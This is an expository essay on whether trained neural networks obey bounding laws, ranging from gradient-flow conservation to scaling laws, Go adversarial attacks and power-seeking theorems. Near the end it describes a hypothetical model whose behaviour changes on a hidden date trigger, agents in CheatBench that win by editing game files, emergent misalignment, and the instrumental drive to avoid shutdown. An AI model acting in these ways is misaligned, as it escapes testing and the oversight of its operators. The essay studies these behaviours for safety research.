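Let h be a quantity that gradient flow conserves for every dataset. Its gradient ∇h, the direction in parameter space in which h rises fastest, must be perpendicular to every direction in which a training example could move the parameters. Otherwise, training on that example would change h.

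Now let q be a quantity that depends only on the network's outputs, such as its answer to one question or the difference between two answers. By the chain rule,

∇q = Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀaᵢ,

where J(xᵢ) describes how the output for input xᵢ responds to each parameter, and aᵢ describes how q responds to that output. A training example with the same input pushes the parameters along J(xᵢ)ᵀb, where b is the slope of the error with respect to the output. Changing the example's correct answer changes b. If the possible values of b between them cover every direction in which the output can move, then ∇q is a combination of possible training pushes. Squared error and most other common error measures meet this condition.

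If q were also conserved, ∇q would have to be perpendicular to all of those pushes while being a combination of them. Only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, so q must be the same for all neighbouring parameter settings. Therefore, if changing the parameters slightly can change some aspect of a network's behaviour, training on some dataset would change it too. The only conserved properties of behaviour are those that do not depend on the parameters.

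Two results by Nguyen and Montúfar also imply that a network's behaviour does not reveal its conserved quantities. They prove that every conserved quantity h has a corresponding symmetry that moves the parameters along ∇h, and that for common error measures this symmetry leaves the network's function unchanged. So wherever ∇h is not zero, moving the parameters this way can raise or lower h without changing any output. For example, the settings (u, v) = (2, 1), (4, ½) and (8, ¼) all compute 2x, but their values of u² − v² are 3, about 16 and about 64.

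Energy conservation limited the speed of the mass on a spring because the energy depends partly on the speed. The output of the two-parameter network depends on uv, which can take any value whatever the value of u² − v², so conserving u² − v² does not limit the output.

### Where the argument fails

Classifiers usually learn with cross-entropy, an error measure that compares the probabilities from a softmax with the correct category. Each training example pushes some of the raw scores before the softmax up and others down, by amounts that add up to zero. In a classifier with a single layer of weights, the sum of the scores for any given input therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, even for inputs unlike any in the data. This law is exact, but it is useless for predicting which category the classifier prefers, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities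 unchanged.

The argument also requires a law that holds for every dataset. Training on a particular dataset can conserve additional quantities, and behaviour does reveal some of them. The simple formula for the climate emulators' confusion of carbon dioxide with sea temperature is an example. In that formula, land warming was a × (sea warming) + b × (rise in carbon dioxide), and the two inputs always rose by equal amounts. Every training example therefore pushes a and b equally, so gradient flow conserves a − b while it brings a + b to 1.5.

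| Start (a, b) | a − b throughout | End (a, b) | Predicted land warming if only the sea warms, by 4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.75, 0.75) | 3 K |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 6 K |
| (0, 1.9) | −1.9 | (−0.2, 1.7) | −0.8 K |

Here a conserved quantity does determine an extrapolation, and anyone who knows the starting values can calculate the prediction in advance. But those values were arbitrary and contain no information about the climate. Because the quantity is conserved, training adds no information to the model about a case that the data did not cover.

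Something similar happens in the first layer of a deeper network. If a pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image, the weights attached to it keep their initial values under gradient flow. If that pixel is bright in a later image, these untrained weights affect the output. Their effect is harder to calculate than in the climate formula, because training has changed the layers after them.

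Symmetric data can also create new conserved quantities. Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, studied a linear model with three weights. They trained it with squared error on data in which every example also appeared with its three inputs rotated, so that (x₁, x₂, x₃) came with (x₂, x₃, x₁) and (x₃, x₁, x₂). Gradient flow then conserves

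(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃).

If the weights start out differing from their average by 4, −2 and −2, they may later differ by 2, −1 and −1, but the proportions stay the same. Anyone can work out a linear model's weights, and therefore this ratio, from its outputs. In a test with 12 training points and 150 ordinary training steps, the ratio stayed constant almost to the precision of the computer. Without the rotated copies, it changed by far more.

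This law is also of limited use for predicting behaviour, because the differences between the weights shrink as the model learns that the order of its inputs does not matter. Galley and colleagues proved that a finite symmetry in the data almost never creates a new conserved quantity for a family of error measures that includes logistic loss, a common choice for classification.

### What the conserved values do affect

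Conserved values influence how fast a network learns. In the two-parameter example, with c standing for u² − v², the product uv changes at the rate

d(uv)/dt = (6 − uv)(u² + v²) = (6 − uv)√(c² + 4(uv)²).

A network that starts at (20, 0.1) computes 2x, just like one that starts at (2, 1), but at first it learns 80 times as fast. Someone who watched the outputs during training could therefore work out the size of c, though not its sign.

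Batch normalization has a similar effect. The norm of the weight vector just before it does not affect the output during training, but if the norm doubles, each step turns the vector by only a quarter as much. Kunin and colleagues show that finite steps increase the norm and weight decay reduces it. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the two effects balance when each step turns the vector by about a quarter of a degree.

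When several solutions fit the data, the conserved value can also influence which one training reaches. Take the network f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), for which gradient flow conserves u² − v₁² − v₂². Marcotte and colleagues derived an equation for how the function changes during training, and it contains this conserved value as a constant. Suppose the only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 6. The two networks below both start out computing x₁.

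| Start | Conserved value | Function after training | Answer when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 100, v = (0.01, 0) | about 10,000 | 3.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ | 3.5 |
| u = 0.01, v = (100, 0) | about −10,000 | 6x₁ | 6 |

Training the first network changes almost only v, by equal amounts in both directions. Training the second changes almost only u, which scales up whatever the network already computed. Both networks fit the training example but give different outputs for other inputs. Even so, the final functions do not reveal the conserved values. For instance, the network with u = 6 and v = (1, 0) also computes 6x₁, and its conserved value is 35. Predicting the difference in advance would require knowing the starting parameters as well as the data.

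With a ReLU, the conserved value can even determine whether training succeeds. Let f(x) = u × max(0, vx), and suppose it is trained on positive inputs with target −6x. Before training, the starting points (u, v) = (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the same output for every input. From (2, 1), u² − v² stays at 3, so u² cannot fall below 3 and u cannot become negative. Instead v falls to zero, the ReLU switches off, and training stops with the network outputting zero for every input. From (1, 2), u² − v² stays at −3, so v remains positive while u passes through zero, and the network learns the target.

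## Whether any other regularity could bound what a trained network does

Energy conservation limited the speed of a mass on a spring whatever fluid the damper contained. To do similar work for a trained neural network, a quantity would have to meet four requirements:

1. It holds on inputs unlike the training data, and still holds after further training.
2. It differs between networks whose behaviour differs in ways that matter.
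3. Someone can calculate or measure it.
4. Its value rules some behaviour out.

The quantities that training conserves fail the second and fourth criteria because they can differ between networks with identical outputs. The table shows how six other candidates do.

| Candidate | Holds on new inputs and after more training | Differs when behaviour does | Measurable | Rules behaviour out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
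| Built-in symmetry | Yes | No | Yes | A little |
| Limit on how fast outputs change | If engineers enforce it throughout | Partly | Only loosely for language models | Near inputs with known outputs |
| Scaling law for training loss | On similar data | Only on average | Yes | No |
| Similar representations | Unclear | No | Yes, but methods disagree | No |
| Learning coefficient | No | Not reliably | Approximately | No |
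| Physical limits on computation | Yes | No | Yes | Only what costs too much |

### Symmetry built into the network

Engineers can build a symmetry into a network that no amount of training will break. Let f be any network that takes in an image, and let R turn the image by 90 degrees. The average

F(x) = ¼[f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]

is the same for x and Rx, because turning the image only changes the order of the four terms. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) points out that this kind of invariance holds exactly, for any weights, whereas training on transformed copies of the data only encourages it. In its experiments, a two-layer network trained on transformed copies failed on all but the smallest problems. A network with the averaging built in solved much larger ones from the same information.

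In an *equivariant* network, rotating the input rotates the output in the same way, just as rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that such networks gain more from extra data and computing power than ordinary ones, so their advantage grows with scale. But *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites other work suggesting that exact symmetry may limit networks' performance as data increases.

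A symmetry constrains only how a network's outputs for an input and its transformed copies relate to each other. Two networks can both ignore a molecule's orientation while one gives the right energy and the other gives twice that value. Symmetry can also rule out correct answers, since an image classifier that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves more generally that an equivariant network learns the same solution whether or not its training examples had a usual orientation, so it loses any information the orientation carried.

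For a language model, a useful symmetry would be giving equivalent answers to reworded requests. But nobody can specify all rewordings as exact operations, as one can with rotations, so there is no defined set to average over. Existing models can be very far from having this symmetry. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of eight questions and gave them to models fine-tuned on harmful data. On a 100-point scale for harmfulness, the scores for a single question varied by 50 to 75 points on average.

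### Limits on how fast outputs change

A function f has a *Lipschitz bound* K if |f(x) − f(y)| is never more than K times |x − y|. Such a bound can guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. If each category's score has a bound of 1 and the highest score is 1 above the next highest, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer.

The bounds of successive layers multiply. If each of 50 layers can triple a difference, the bound for the whole network is 3⁵⁰, or about 10²⁴. The true slope is probably far smaller, because an input would have to be the worst case for every layer at once, but multiplying the bounds can't show that it is smaller.

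The attention layers of a language model cause a further problem because they multiply quantities computed from the input by one another. The slope of such a product can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does when x grows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, reports no known transformer (the usual design for language models) with certificates comparable to those of older image networks.

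Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the design and enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout training. With a bound below 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out any behavior of practical interest.

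A language model must also change its output sharply in response to some small changes in input to be correct. For example, adding "not" to an instruction should reverse the response. Even a tight bound on how fast the output can change allows more variation farther from the tested inputs, so it is least informative for the distant inputs that matter most in extrapolation.

### Scaling laws for training loss

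The *loss* of a language model measures how badly it predicts text, averaged over many examples. As *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, researchers usually fit it with

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, and e the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other constants also come from fitting.

These laws extrapolate well over moderate distances. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted one to training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and it correctly predicted the result of a run 12 times larger than any of them. *Skaling* (2026) used a different formula to predict the loss of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the usual formula's error. The predictions get worse further out. *Small-Scale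 Experiments* (2026) compared laws fitted to separate samples of 128 small runs each. The laws agreed near the data but gave very different values of e, which dominates the prediction for very large models.

Even a scaling law that predicted average loss perfectly would not predict how a model behaves in rare cases. Suppose a model's loss is 2 on ordinary text but 10 on one document in a million. Those documents raise the average loss by 0.000008, while a 0.60% error in predicting the average is 0.012, or 1,500 times as much.

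Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The run that landed on the predicted curve matched its predicted benchmark scores too, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes predictions of task performance as much noisier in general. It adds that training after the main run can change performance substantially without changing the computing power used to make those predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that using computing power to predict loss, and then loss to predict task scores, was less reliable than fitting the scores directly to computing power.

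### Similar representations

A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers one of its inner layers produces. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when one handles images and the other text. The evidence also suggests that the similarity grows as the networks improve. They compare this to universality in physics.

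How similar two networks appear depends on how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing between the two networks' inputs to estimate the score expected by chance. Most of the apparent agreement in overall structure then disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that some large-scale relationships also survive the correction, while agreement on actual distances is much weaker. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers have not settled what the representations are converging towards.

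Physicists can say which properties put a material in a universality class and which exponents follow. Nobody can yet do this for networks. Even networks with identical representations could behave differently, because the last layer typically multiplies the representation by a set of weights, and reversing the sign of those weights reverses the answer. For example, a model that represents a request as dangerous could refuse it or help with it.

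### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, assigns each solution a *learning coefficient* λ. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose error is higher by less than ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a small λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives λ = d/2 for an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, and less for models like neural networks. In the two-parameter network that computes uvx, the settings that nearly satisfy uv = 6 form a strip along a curve. The strip's width shrinks as √ε, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

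*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that after training on n examples, the expected error on new ones is about λ/n. This result is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data, but it does not directly apply to gradient descent. It also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it does not cover extrapolation.

The coefficient does help explain which solution learning is more likely to reach. *Patterning* (2026) notes that it decides between solutions with equal loss. According to the theory, with 1,000 examples, a solution is roughly 1,000 times as likely as one with the same loss whose λ is higher by 1.

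Unlike u² − v², the learning coefficient λ stays the same under a smooth change of parameter coordinates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sketches this result. But λ is a poor guide to behaviour. Networks that have learned 6x and −6x both have λ = ½. A network that computes uv²x outputs zero for every input at both (u, v) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), but if zero is the right answer, λ is ½ at the first setting and ¼ at the second.

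λ also doesn't stay fixed during training. Researchers' estimates of it jump when a network forms new internal structure, which makes it useful for detecting such changes. Most of this work has used small networks, and exact values are hard to get. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits for some solutions of a three-layer network.

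### Physical limits on energy and computation

Every AI system runs on hardware that obeys the laws of physics. No signal can cross 10,000 km in less than about 33 milliseconds. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This limit, which Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

Limits like these can rule out a particular method. A computer that tried every possible 256-bit encryption key, erasing just one bit per attempt, would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which the Sun would take more than 10²² years to produce. Greater intelligence or further training would not help a system that has to search this way. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle escape Landauer's limit, but would still need time.) The limit does not protect the encrypted message, however, because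 an AI could use very little energy to find a flaw in the encryption or persuade someone to hand over the key.

Physical limits are therefore the closest match to energy conservation among the six candidates. But they barely restrict which output a network gives, because a chip uses about the same energy to print "yes" as to print "no".

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of neural networks is emerging, and that it looks like a branch of physics. They call it *learning mechanics*. Part of their evidence is that researchers can solve simplified networks exactly, as physicists solve the harmonic oscillator, and that very wide networks become simpler to describe, much as a gas does when physicists treat the number of its molecules as infinite. The theory also lets engineers tune the step size on a small network and carry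 it over to a large one.

Their best example of a simple law concerns *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the error around the current parameters. Near the bottom of a valley with error ½sx², where s is the sharpness, a training step of size η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, x overshoots the bottom by more at each step. In experiments that use all the data at every step, s typically rises to about 2/η and hovers around it without training diverging, and theorists can now explain much of this behavior. This is a good law by the standards of physics, but it describes how training proceeds and doesn't predict what the finished network will output.

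Simon and colleagues say that the theory favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". In physics the average and the worst case are often nearly the same. The pressure in a tyre, for example, is an average over so many molecules that a sudden drop to half is too unlikely to worry about. A network's response to one strange prompt is harder to predict from an average, much as the strength of a glass rod depends on its worst crack rather than its typical one.

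In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, the mathematician Jacob Hilton explains why rare cases matter for safety. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers might never produce an input that triggers the change. A failure can also be so infrequent that tests will probably miss it. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in a billion responses, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a service that gives a billion responses a day will produce one daily on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models that look safe in ordinary tests often have harmful outputs that are rare enough for the tests to miss but common enough to occur in use.

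Hilton and his colleagues tried to estimate such probabilities in transformers with one to four layers. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed only enough computing for about 100,000 runs. Methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than a method that used the network's internal numbers. More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presented a method that beats sampling by calculating from the weights, but it has good guarantees only for untrained networks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into more likely stages. For example, nine successive stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. All these methods require someone to specify the catastrophe and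 the range of inputs first.

Simon and colleagues answer several other objections, though none of their answers deals with rare failures. They respond to the objection that decades of theory have produced little by saying that deep learning's success is recent and that experiments now take little time and money. They accept that explaining a whole language model is far off, but expect partial theories to be useful sooner. They liken their work to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and think AI needs all three. They also argue that even if AI systems soon understand themselves, the people who have to oversee them will still want a theory that humans can follow.

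*Quick paper review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, finds stronger reasons to expect some theory than to expect a useful one. Its author had heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind has not helped them with large language models, and saw no prospect of using it to audit a particular network. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* is more hopeful, because researchers already know the basic law of training, whereas physicists usually have to discover theirs. That is a real advantage, but weather forecasters also know the equations of fluid flow and still have to measure the weather and approximate the clouds.

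### Constitutive relations for networks

Even if no general law bounds a network's behaviour, developers might measure how networks respond to training, as engineers measure how steel responds to stress. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, does this for single training steps. The effect of one training example on the model's answer to another is a product of three factors: how wrong the model was on the first example, how similarly it treats the two, and a term that keeps its probabilities adding up to one. This formula follows from the rule for updating the parameters, but developers have to measure the similarity for each network, much as engineers measure stiffness for each material.

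Developers would prefer a law for whole datasets, especially for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues proposed one. They fed 822 prompts and the harmful training data to the original model and measured how far each prompt's representation lay from the centre of the training data. After training, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. This somewhat overstates how well the law works, because the correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the network gave the best result.

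The law failed when they reworded eight questions or added random tokens to them. Correlations then ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A more detailed measure, which used a direction in the representation as well as distance, gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But fitting that direction required harmfulness scores from the trained model, so a developer could not use the measure to decide whether to train the model.

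An engineer can use strain to tell whether the beams of a new building are within the tested range. Distance from the training data can't do the same for prompts, because a few meaningless tokens were enough to make it unreliable. Without a better variable, a developer can't tell whether a new prompt is inside the tested range.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, made a more demanding attempt. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, with multiple-choice questions. Their forecasting system combines four numbers that are available before training:

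- how often this misbehaviour appeared after other training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards it, as judged by an AI that reads the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way

They tested the system on the five most capable models and on new datasets, neither of which they had used to fit it. Given one case where misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the system ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast were right 48% to 65% of the time. The system's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, and forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.17, so the improvement is modest.

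The forecasts were less useful for open-ended behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspect examples from a public collection of conversations, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in longer simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. All the training was supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so the forecasts remain untested on reinforcement learning and full-scale training.

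Any such law will probably need separate measurements for each model, as an equation of state does for each material. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mostly in very large ones. Stopping training earlier usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task, so the amount of training matters as well as the data. The law will also need to predict more than an overall rate of misalignment, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with nearly identical overall rates can differ substantially in which kinds of misbehaviour they show.

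## Predicting the outcome of a strong optimizer without predicting its moves

Another way to predict an AI system's behaviour is to start from its goal, which none of those regularities depends on. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's next move but can be almost certain of losing. If the same reasoning works for a powerful optimizer, people could predict the outcome it will reach without understanding its parameters.

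### Kasparov and the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument in a 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is stronger changes only his prediction of the result.

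Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive, and he would be just as confident if the drive began elsewhere in the city. He needs to know only that his friend wants to reach the airport, plans competently and knows the roads, whereas a weather forecaster needs accurate initial conditions.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the argument more precise using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Suppose you play Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, assign a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On any given turn, your predictions for the two programs are the same, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue because it will sooner or later pick one of the bad moves you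 thought unlikely.

An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but one by Deep Blue probably exploits something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a famous case from Go, AlphaGo's "Move 37", which went against centuries of conventional wisdom.

You can hold these different expectations only because you can't calculate far enough ahead. With unlimited time, you could work out Deep Blue's moves exactly. The Arbital page *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw against the strongest computer.

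### How a gas differs from a chess player

Suppose someone connects two rigid, insulated tanks holding equal amounts of argon, one at 300 K and the other at 500 K. The energy of argon is proportional to its temperature and the total energy can't change, so both tanks end up at 400 K. Nobody could predict the paths of the individual molecules. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that even for a pinball bouncing between disks, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk.

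Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that predictable outcomes from unpredictable steps are nothing special. One pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another made the same point about coin tosses in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post.

But the probabilities of individual coin tosses are enough to predict the outcome of many. If each toss is 50:50, 10,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. RandomBlue shows that this doesn't work for chess, because the same move probabilities can occur with very different results. To predict the winner, you also have to know that Deep Blue is trying to win.

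A gas also needs nothing to guide it to an even temperature, since nearly every arrangement of its molecules has one. But random moves hardly ever beat a grandmaster, and a strong player reaches that rare outcome by responding to whatever happens during the game. One reader compared this to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 °C as the weather changes.

The thermostat also shows how a conservation law differs from a forecast based on a goal. Suppose the heater supplies at most 2,000 watts, and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is −10 °C outside, energy conservation means the heater can't keep the room above 10 °C, whatever the setting. The forecast of 20 °C is right only if someone has chosen that setting, the thermostat works and the weather is mild enough for the heater to reach that temperature.

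### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1 + 1) | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1/(1 + 0.316) | 0.76 |
| 400 | 1/(1 + 0.1) | 0.91 |
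| 800 | 1/(1 + 0.01) | 0.99 |

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). With K = 10, a player who was expected to score 0.91 gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. The formula doesn't use openings or tactics, so it can predict the result between two players who have never met.

The Elo rating system assumes that a single number describes how well a player does against everyone. If Anna is 400 points above Ben and Ben is 400 above Carl, Anna must be 800 above Carl. The system cannot represent a loop like rock-paper-scissors, where Anna usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Carl, and Carl usually beats Anna.

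This kind of forecast requires a known goal, fixed rules and a measure of the optimizer's strength. For example, a grandmaster bribed to lose may play with great skill and still lose. Trained AI systems can also have the wrong goal, because the process that finds brilliant moves also finds solutions that satisfy "the letter of a reward definition while violating its spirit", as *AI Finds A Way* puts it.

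Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't tip the board over. We can no longer safely assume this of AI agents with access to a computer. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents chess and Go positions to win against strong programs, and leaves the game and opponent files where the agents can edit them. An agent that wins by rewriting the position has achieved its goal, but its chess rating would not have predicted the win.

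Strength is the easiest of the three to establish when there are enough games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalculated ratings for an online strategy game from 173,776 ranked games among 14,616 players, and its AI agent came first under every rating system and setting. But these ratings measure strength only against the kinds of opponents that took part.

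### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

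The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo searched few or no moves ahead. After the researchers blocked that method, a new adversary learned a better one. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until a move before the capture.

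This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to beat the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

By Elo's formula, a 97.3% score puts the adversary more than 600 Elo points above KataGo. Yet Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the same adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. No set of ratings can fit these results, because the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats everyone else.

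People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom the Financial Times described as one level below the top amateur ranking, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most of its readers probably couldn't do the same, so the trick still takes a lot of skill.

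KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting about one in a thousand of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information step by step from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can compare distant points directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each version.

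| Version of the Go program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

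The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, the adversary's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. But newly trained adversaries still beat every defence, and another adversary learned a trick that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

Ju, Wu and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Their network combines the two designs and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, they tested it on 24 recorded games and did not train a new adversary against it. Tseng and colleagues' defences had also worked well against a fixed attack.

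KataGo's rating is still an excellent guide to how it will do against ordinary opponents, but the rating failed to predict its results against an opponent designed to beat it, which was outside the tested regime. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument could reply that the researchers were also optimizers with a known goal, and that anyone who bet on them would have won. KataGo also couldn't learn from its defeats during a match, as a more general AI might. But the program in the nine-round experiment did learn between rounds, and it still lost 42% of its games to an adversary trained with about a quarter as much computing.

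### When nobody knows the goal

Everybody knows a chess program's goal, but Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that people often don't know the precise goal of a system in the real world. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that some predictions are possible even so. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paper clips could both use more money and computing power, and neither can succeed after someone switches it off. Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the tendency of many different final goals to favour the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

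Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They describe the world as a finite set of states, and a goal as a reward for each state. An optimal agent chooses actions that earn the greatest total reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less. A state's "power" is roughly how well an optimal agent starting there does on average across many possible goals.

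Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. It maximizes only its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of these assignments and one of the other states has it in 18, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of these goals. With 99 other states, staying on would be optimal for 99% of the goals.

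The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, then across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the first action is the better choice at least as often as the second. This holds even if no reward is given specifically for power or survival.

The result depends on how we count states. If we distinguish between being off in the kitchen, the hall and the garage, the robot has three "off" states and three "on" states, and staying on is optimal for only half the goals. Turner later pointed out that the tendency also disappears if goals can reward any complete history of actions and observations. With two buttons and ten presses, each first press leaves 512 possible sequences, so neither button leaves more options than the other.

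The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the agent be easy to redirect, meaning that changing its goal changes which outcome it brings about. But the theorem still relies on counting possible goals, and doesn't determine which of them training will produce.

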